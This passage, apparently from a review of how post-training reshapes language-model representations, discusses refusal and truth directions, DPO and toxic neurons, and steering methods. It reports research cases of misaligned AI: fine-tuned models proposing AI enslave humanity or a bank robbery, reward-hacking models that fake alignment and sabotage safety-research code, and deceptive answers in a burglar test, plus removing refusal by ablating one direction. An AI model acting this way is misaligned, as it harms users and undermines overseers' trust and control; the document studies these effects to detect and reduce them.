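| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so these tokens affect more than style. Where the models differed, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. This suggests that the training mostly makes good lines of reasoning more likely, rather than creating new ones. But the base model couldn't have made the swaps alone, because the software used the trained model to decide where to intervene and what to write.

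Training on examples changes the probabilities at more positions than reinforcement learning does. *Sparse but Critical* found this when both methods started from the same base model, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) report the same pattern. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs the model already produces, while written examples can contain anything.

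### How much information does post-training add?

"Knowledge" and "style" are vague terms, which made the hypothesis hard to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with the length of a computer program. If $\theta$ is a model's weights, the complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ on a task $T$ is

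$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can run the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. On this definition, the hypothesis says that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

This is clearly true for some tasks. Unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Reaching a model's best score can take a far larger program. For the base version of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, performance levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference.

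Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They also answer the earlier objection that more examples keep helping, pointing out that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. But SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% with post-training, so it may also have added abilities. The increase is hard to interpret because the post-training data included examples for this test.

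Program length also does not measure how much a model's representations change. A short prompt can alter the activations at every layer, and a few bits of information can switch a model from one kind of behaviour to another.

### Knowledge, truth and refusal before and after

Researchers can look for changes in a model's activations. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions given only instruction tuning and with "instruct" models given all of post-training. Its main results come from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

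To find where a model stores a fact, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the model's activations for the true statement, then ran the false one and replaced a single activation vector with the recorded one. If the model then rated the false statement as more likely to be true, that layer and token had carried relevant information. Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map for each model. The maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements.

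In another experiment, activation vectors moved from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but vectors moved the other way often failed. Post-training therefore kept the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones.

The training also left the direction for truth largely intact. Du and colleagues computed this direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A probe built from the base model classified the instruct model's activations about as accurately as a probe built from the instruct model, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on all six test sets. Steering with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering with the instruct model's. However, the statements were simple factual ones, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model uses the same direction when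 it gives medical advice.

Refusal was different. The researchers found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each version of Llama. They removed that direction from the instruct model's activations on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones.

| Direction used on the instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
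|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| From the instruction-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but the base model may have barely had one. It refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction reduced this only to 17%. The direction was still related to refusal, because adding it to the instruction-tuned version made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. On either reading, a model's refusal depends much more on post-training than its representation of truth does. A small amount of further training can also undo refusals fairly easily.

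Post-trained models are often less well calibrated than base models (section 5), and this change remains unexplained. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence without changing its first choice of token. The same neurons had this role before and after training, with similar strength, so they probably don't explain the change in calibration.

### How preference training reduces toxic text

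In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO, section 4) changed GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model that often continued prompts with insults. They trained it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

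The explanation depends on how a feed-forward layer works. Each neuron in the layer has a "key" vector $k_i$ and a "value" vector $v_i$. For an incoming activation vector $h$, the layer adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot h)$$

where $g$ is a function that returns almost nothing when its input is slightly negative. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines what it adds. Lee and colleagues trained a probe for toxicity and found 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in the same direction. Several of them made swear words and insults more likely.

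DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Nearly all of the model's weight vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions. But many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted $h$ so that it no longer activated the toxic neurons. Suppose a neuron's key is (1, 0) and $h$ is (0.5, 2). Their dot product is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If training moves $h$ to (−0.1, 2), the dot product is −0.1 and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its weights are unchanged.

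The trained model still had the capacity to produce toxic text. When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They suggest that the KL penalty encourages training to spread its changes thinly, because this preserves most of the model's other behaviour.

This account turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it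 towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction.

When the researchers copied over the changes in all the neurons that moved away from toxicity, toxicity fell about as much as it did with DPO, and fell further in two of the models. This is partly because they kept the helpful changes and left out the harmful ones. But both studies found that the original toxic neurons were still there. Both used artificial pairs that differed mainly in toxicity, so ordinary preference data, which rewards many qualities at once, could have more complicated effects.

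### Emergent misalignment

If training mostly changes which of a model's existing tendencies it uses, training on a narrow task might also activate a broad tendency. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI.

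The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These answers included harmful or violent advice and a proposal that AI should enslave humanity. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the effect appeared in several leading models of the time, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

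In a control experiment, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the user's request presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not responsible. The effect also differs from a simple loss of refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its review of this research that the model can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions.

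In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiments by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

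Several of their results help to narrow down the cause:

- A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned too, so the effect isn't just the loss of safety training.
- Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.
- Bad examples did not have to make up the whole dataset. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.
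- Reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, also caused misalignment. Since a reward is only a number, the model couldn't have copied malice from the text of the examples.

### The persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features (section 2). They trained it on the model's activations for pretraining text, and it gave them 2.1 million features. The search then had three steps:

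1. They ran the original and the misaligned models on the same test questions and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most.
2. They steered the original model towards each feature to see whether this caused misalignment, and steered the misaligned models away from it to see whether this reduced it.
3. They interpreted the features with the strongest effects by looking at the pretraining text that activated them most.

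Of the ten features that remained, the most powerful responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the main experiments, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

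The feature also gave an early warning, since its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The damage was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced misalignment to 0.1% using secure code and 0.5% using good health advice.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Wang and colleagues propose that during pretraining a model learns to represent many kinds of character, because the text it predicts was written by and about many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the representation of a malicious or careless character, since that is an easy way to make those answers more likely. That character has other habits too, so the model's behaviour also changes in other areas.

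A simple calculation shows why this could happen quickly. Suppose a model's output is a mixture of two characters, and it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. The helpful character inserts a security flaw without being asked 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each example of unrequested insecure code then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50:

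| Examples seen | Odds of malicious to helpful | Share of malicious character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 3 | 125 | 99% |

If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, the helpful character provides it too. The examples then favour neither character and the odds don't change, which matches the control experiment. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula, and real models change much more slowly and less completely. But the calculation shows how examples with the same code could have different effects.

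Very small changes to the weights are enough. Some researchers have induced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which changes a single weight matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$. The layer's output for an activation vector $h$ then becomes

$$Wh + (b \cdot h)\,a$$

so all the adapter can do is add more or less of one direction, $a$. It would be surprising if so simple a change could build a malicious character from nothing.

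*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea more directly. Its experiments identified a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, shared by four unrelated domains of bad data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. These results are good evidence that broad misalignment works through directions the model already has.

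The direction for honesty seems to survive this training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the trained model with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, so the model could still respond to its old representation of honesty. Steering also reduced misaligned answers, but only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so restoring honesty did not undo all of the change.

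### The assistant as one character among many

If a model can represent many characters, the helpful assistant that users normally meet is one of them. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for its place among the others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play many roles and averaged its activations for each role to get one vector per role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

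The default assistant lay close to one end of the first and most important direction, only 0.03 away on a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles. On the other nine directions the researchers checked, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so it was not extreme in general. The researchers interpret the first direction as a measure of how similar a role is to the assistant, and call it the assistant axis.

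This fits the persona explanation, because it means that moving a model's activations along one main direction takes it away from its usual character. But the toxic persona may not be the same as the far end of the assistant axis, since many roles that differ from an assistant, such as a poet or a ghost, are not malicious.

### Rival explanations

Alternatively, broad misalignment may be a by-product of optimisation that requires no coherent character. Training would change whichever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions would happen to affect other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues against this explanation because removing the persona directions from the weight updates, instead of from the activations, made almost no difference. The test is not decisive, since changes to other weights could still have moved the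 activations along the same directions.

A related explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Other researchers have avoided broad misalignment by adding a KL penalty to the training objective, so narrow solutions exist, but ordinary training doesn't seem to favour them. Such a preference for broad solutions would be an inductive bias (section 5).

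Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow training predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in partly overlapping directions. Both results suggest that the model's existing representations determine where the misalignment spreads. They are compatible with both the persona explanation and a more general one, in which training on some inputs also changes the model's behaviour on inputs it represents similarly.

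Part of the effect may also come from how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different AI judges or thresholds. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. A model that has learned to give wrong answers may give harmful advice because it has become worse at the task. These problems apply less to the OpenAI results, because OpenAI used a stricter definition of misalignment, excluded incoherent answers and did manual checks. But they make rates from different studies hard to compare, and it is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects.

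### From bad advice to reward hacking

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but they might do something similar by accident if training rewards a model for cheating on its tests (section 6). Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active.

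Anthropic found a broader effect in November 2025. Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Claude's training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The tasks were realistic, although the researchers had made cheating more likely by describing it in advance.

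They also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, much as it had when Betley and colleagues presented insecure code as teaching material. In both experiments, the model learned from what the behaviour implied about the character producing it, as well as from the behaviour itself, and a reward based only on whether the tests passed doesn't measure that implication.

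## How can representations be shaped directly?

Developers can train a model's activations towards a target, change them while the model runs (steering), build named concepts into the architecture, or compute a reward from them. Only one of the five methods below is meant to make representations more similar to those of humans, while the others are meant to produce representations that developers specify. All five can change behaviour, sometimes with little loss of the model's other abilities, but prompting often controls what a model writes better than steering does.

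| Method | How it uses representations | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting similarity judgements | Moves items closer together or further apart until the layout fits people's choices | Human-similar |
| Steering or training along a direction | Adds or removes the direction for a trait | Specified |
| Loss on activations | Penalises the difference between two representations | Specified |
| Concept bottleneck | Gives each named concept its own neuron | Specified |
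| Features as rewards | Scores outputs with a probe on activations | Specified |

### Fitting people's similarity judgements

A simple way to make a model's representations more like people's is to adjust the vectors it produces without changing the model. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) kept a network's features fixed and learned only a weight for each one, so that the similarities between items fitted people's judgements.

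Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, learned a full linear transform for vision models. If $x_i$ is a model's vector for image $i$, the new vector is $Wx_i + b$, and the similarity of two images is

$$S_{ij} = (Wx_i + b) \cdot (Wx_j + b)$$

The data were the 4.7 million human judgements mentioned in section 2, in which people picked the odd one out of three images. Picking the odd one out amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. The probability of choosing the pair $\{a, b\}$ from images $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

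$$p = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log p$ for the pairs that people chose. Suppose the similarity of "bicycle" and "unicycle" is 2, and that of each to "giraffe" is 0. The probability of pairing the two cycles is then 0.79, and the loss is 0.24 if a person made the same choice.

Minimising this loss alone damages the representation. The triplets were random, so people's choices mostly reflected broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, and the transform was free to discard finer distinctions. In a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, only 12.2% of images kept their nearest neighbour. The researchers therefore added two terms and called the result the gLocal transform:

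$$\min_{W, b}\; (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\, \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{global}}$ is the loss above, and $L_{\text{local}}$ grows when an image's neighbours change. The last term pulls $W$ towards a matrix that would rescale every vector equally and leave the layout unchanged; $\bar{w}$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. With these terms, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. The table gives results for the same model.

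| | Original | Fitted to people's choices only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on the odd one out | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy after five examples per category | 68% | 48% | 70% |
| Detecting images that don't belong (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The second row fits the argument in section 3 that the layout matters most when a model must learn something new from little data. A human-like layout improved performance slightly, while careless fitting lowered it by 20 percentage points. The gain seems to depend on the human information, because training on deliberately wrong odd-one-out choices either changed nothing or made performance much worse. Models trained only to label ImageNet photographs did not benefit consistently. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform works only if a model already represents the concepts that people use.

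Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, went on to change the models' own weights. They had far too few human judgements to do this directly, so they used a "teacher" model to produce more:

1. They fitted a linear transform to a large vision model, matching how divided people were on each triplet as well as which answer they chose. This teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, where disagreement between people limits any model to about 67%.
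2. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's vectors, then drew triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. They recorded the teacher's probability for each of the three possible pairs.
4. They fine-tuned other vision models to give similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

If $q_T$ and $q_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a triplet, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the student's weights before and during training, the objective is

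$$\min_\theta\; \mathrm{KL}(q_T \,\Vert\, q_S) + \lambda \lVert \theta_0 - \theta \rVert^2$$

averaged over triplets. On a new test with judgements from 473 people, the models' agreement with the majority on triplets from broadly different categories rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. One person agrees with the majority 62% of the time. Learning from a single example per category improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy on photographs chosen to fool vision models rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So the training had no general cost in capability, though it didn't help on every task. The researchers caution that human judgements contain mistakes and vary between cultures, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

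### Language models and brain recordings

There is much less evidence for language models. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that their method could help with language models too, because next-token prediction mostly teaches a model to distinguish between likely words and teaches it little about how unlikely words relate to each other. This is plausible, since disagreements about improbable tokens barely affect the loss (section 3).

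*Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf, 2023) sketches a way to pretrain a language model on concepts as well as tokens, but its proof of concept is a simpler method that processes the outputs of existing models. This method improved the models' behaviour, making predictions more robust and closer to human intuition, but did not change their representations.

Researchers have also trained language models to predict brain recordings. In a typical set-up, if $A(\theta)$ holds a model's activations for a text and $B$ the brain activity of people who read or heard it, training would minimise

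$$\lVert B - A(\theta)M \rVert^2$$

by adjusting both the linear map $M$ and the model's weights $\theta$. This encourages the activations to carry information that predicts brain activity. As with the regression studies in section 2, a good fit doesn't require a human-similar layout, and the recordings are only a weak signal. A loss of this kind would probably also need a penalty like the ones above to keep the model from losing abilities that the recordings don't reflect.

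### Finding a direction and steering along it

Methods that target a specified representation can start from a few examples of a concept instead of millions of judgements. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field and applied its methods to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the work into two steps. In representation reading, researchers give the model contrasting inputs and use the differences in its activations to find a direction. In representation control, they use that direction to change the model's behaviour.

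The simplest direction is the difference in means (section 1). If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activation vectors for text with and without a trait, then

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation vector while the model runs and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the average with the trait is (3, 1) and the average without it is (1, 1). The direction is (2, 0). If the current vector is (2.5, 4), subtracting half of the direction gives

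$$(2.5,\, 4) - 0.5 \times (2,\, 0) = (1.5,\, 4)$$

The second number is unchanged because its average was the same in both sets of text. If the texts with the trait were also longer, and the second number reflected length, their average might be (3, 2). The direction would then be (2, 1), and subtracting half of it would give (1.5, 3.5), changing the number for length as well as the one for the trait. The quality of a direction therefore depends on how closely the two sets of text match apart from the trait.

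Zou and colleagues' own method is linear artificial tomography. It groups activation vectors into pairs, takes the difference within each pair, scales the differences to the same length, and finds the direction along which they vary most.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated method for finding persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. Researchers describe a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, in ordinary language. An automated process then elicits text with and without the trait, records the activations, and subtracts the average without the trait from the average with it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses. Developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations lie along its vector, or suppress it by steering with a negative $\alpha$. Suppression could help when fine-tuning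 has introduced an unwanted trait, as in emergent misalignment (section 7). Later researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

All this aims at specified representations. A vector for flattery says nothing about whether the model arranges flattery, kindness and honesty as people do.

### Training a model along a direction

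Steering has to continue for as long as the model runs. Developers can instead fine-tune the model so that it produces the shifted activations by itself. Zou and colleagues did this for single concepts with a method called LoRRA. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, extended it to general preferences between answers. Their method has three steps:

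1. Fine-tune a model with two instructions, one asking for the kind of answer people prefer and the other for the kind they reject. In a second version, two separate models learn the two kinds of answer.
2. Give the model the same question and answer under each instruction, record its activations at several layers, and subtract. The result, $v$, is the difference between "preferred" and "rejected" for that text.
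3. Fine-tune the original model with LoRA (section 5) so that its activations shift by $\alpha v$.

The loss in the last step is

$$L = \big\lVert A_{\text{trained}} - (A_{\text{original}} + \alpha v) \big\rVert$$

where $A$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer. If the original vector is (2.5, 4), $v$ is (2, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is (3.5, 4). Unlike the objectives in section 4, this one gives the representation a target and doesn't mention the output.

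The researchers compared the method with others on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first column of results shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. The second shows the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Win rate | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | – | 54.9 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 73.5% | 55.9 |
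| Reinforcement learning (RLHF) | 44.7% | 56.2 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 83.7% | 56.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, two models | 87.0% | 56.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, one model | 87.4% | 57.3 |

Human evaluators preferred the one-model version in 41% of comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO in 21%, and rated the rest as ties. The method therefore caused no measured loss of capability. Leaving out the first step, as LoRRA does, gave worse results, so the model apparently had to learn what people prefer before the researchers could extract a useful direction.

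We can learn little from the comparison with reinforcement learning. The model trained that way did far worse than one simply fine-tuned on good answers, which suggests that the training went badly. The advantage over DPO is more credible but small, and it was measured on old models of one size. The preference data, UltraFeedback, are based on GPT-4's scores (section 5), and GPT-4 also judged the win rates.

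Although the training target is internal, preferences still determine it. Nobody has to name the concept that $v$ represents. The method changes how preferences enter the model but can't correct them, so if raters like flattery, $v$ will include flattery.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the most systematic comparison of steering with simpler methods. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while also working the concept into its answer. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: the presence of the concept, whether the answer followed the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

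$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, but an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the instruction gets nothing. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

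| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
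| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Steering vector trained on the desired text | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, especially on the larger model. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept may work poorly for producing it. For every steering method, increasing the strength made the model worse at following instructions.

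Although prompting beat steering, some methods that change representations did well. LoReFT, which learns a change to the activations, came second, and ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did far better than the difference in means. Researchers trained both on the text the model should produce, while most of the weaker methods found a direction from activations alone. But training on the desired text isn't enough by itself, because a simple steering vector trained that way had the lowest score of all.

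Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and another language model writes a description of each one. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions might partly explain the low score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters, and steered the larger Gemma 2 model with those features.

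On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better, and its scores also rose, perhaps because the tags were simpler than the original descriptions. The reply shows that some features steer well when researchers know what they represent, but Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts for which they had found good matches, so a developer who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it. They also describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage", more useful for research than for products.

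The task in AxBench is to mention a topic, which instruction-tuned models do well on request. Steering may be more useful where prompting fails, such as when a model shows a trait despite instructions not to.

### Penalising a difference between activations

Self-other overlap training is meant for such a case. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from research on empathy, which has found that people's brains partly represent others' experiences as they represent their own. The researchers reasoned that a model would have less basis for deceiving someone if it processed a question from that person as it would a question from itself.

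In their test, the prompt tells the model that it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another contains an expensive one, and both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive one. Bob asks which room to go to, and the researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model sends him to the cheap item.

Training used pairs of prompts that differed only in the person. One said "You intend to steal" the item and asked which room the model would recommend to itself. The other said the same about Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations at one layer:

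$$L_{\text{SOO}} = \frac{1}{d} \lVert A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. For (1, 3) and (2, 1), it is (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. The loss doesn't depend on the answer or on whether it is honest. The table shows the rate of deceptive answers, along with scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general ability.

| Model | Before | With a prompt to be honest | After training | MT-Bench |
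|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 |

Here an internal method clearly worked better than a prompt, though the researchers tried only one brief instruction: "Please be honest to Bob in the following scenario". The method lowered general ability by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in the larger models and did not lower it in the smallest. The models could still tell Bob's view from their own. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, they correctly said where Bob thought it was in at least 95% of cases.

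The reduction in deception carried over well to new situations in the larger models but not in Mistral, the smallest. In a treasure hunt story, training reduced deception from about 100% to 0% in Gemma and CalmeRys, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7% of cases.

The evidence does not show that the models became more honest in general. The training prompts closely resembled the main test, and even in the new stories the model had to decide whether to mislead a rival about the location of something valuable. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to name the valuable location. Comparing the method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the language-model experiments compared it only with the prompt. The baseline behaviour is also a questionable example of misalignment, since the model is told in the prompt that it wants to keep others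 from stealing the item.

Although the method originated in neuroscience, researchers use it to produce a representation they have specified. They require two of the model's representations to be alike and don't compare either with a person's. Making the two too similar could also cause errors. A medical assistant, for example, has to keep a patient's beliefs separate from its own assessment, or it may adopt the patient's wrong diagnosis (section 1).

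### Building named concepts into the architecture

The methods so far work with whatever representations a model has learned. A concept bottleneck instead gives named concepts a fixed place in the network. It is an inductive bias in the usual sense (section 5).

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) first presents a version that classifies text. For restaurant and shop reviews, the model computes a score for each of 248 concepts, such as "overpriced", and a final linear layer uses only these scores to decide whether a review is positive. Users can see which concepts led to a decision and remove any they consider unfair. When the researchers removed "overpriced", 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model judged that 79% of them complained about the price. The classifier was 98.1% accurate, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary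 one.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything that a model might write. For this, the researchers placed two layers side by side near the end of Llama-3-8B. One has a neuron for each named concept, and the other has ordinary neurons with no assigned meaning. If $c$ and $u$ are their activations, the scores for the next token are

$$W_c\, c + W_u\, u$$

The risk is that the model will represent the named concepts in $u$ as well, and use those copies instead of the labelled neurons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the concept from $u$, and at the same time trained the ordinary neurons to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The full loss has five terms:

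$$L = L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{token}} + L_{\text{hide}} + L_{\text{detect}} + \lambda R(W_c)$$

The first term rewards the named neurons for identifying the right concept, and the second rewards correct next tokens. $L_{\text{detect}}$ trains the classifier, and $L_{\text{hide}}$ trains the ordinary neurons to make it fail. The last term keeps most of the connections from concepts to tokens small, so that people can read them more easily.

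To test control, the researchers set one concept's neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then checked whether the model's text matched that concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model.

| Dataset | On target | On target without the hiding step | Perplexity | Perplexity of an ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
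| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

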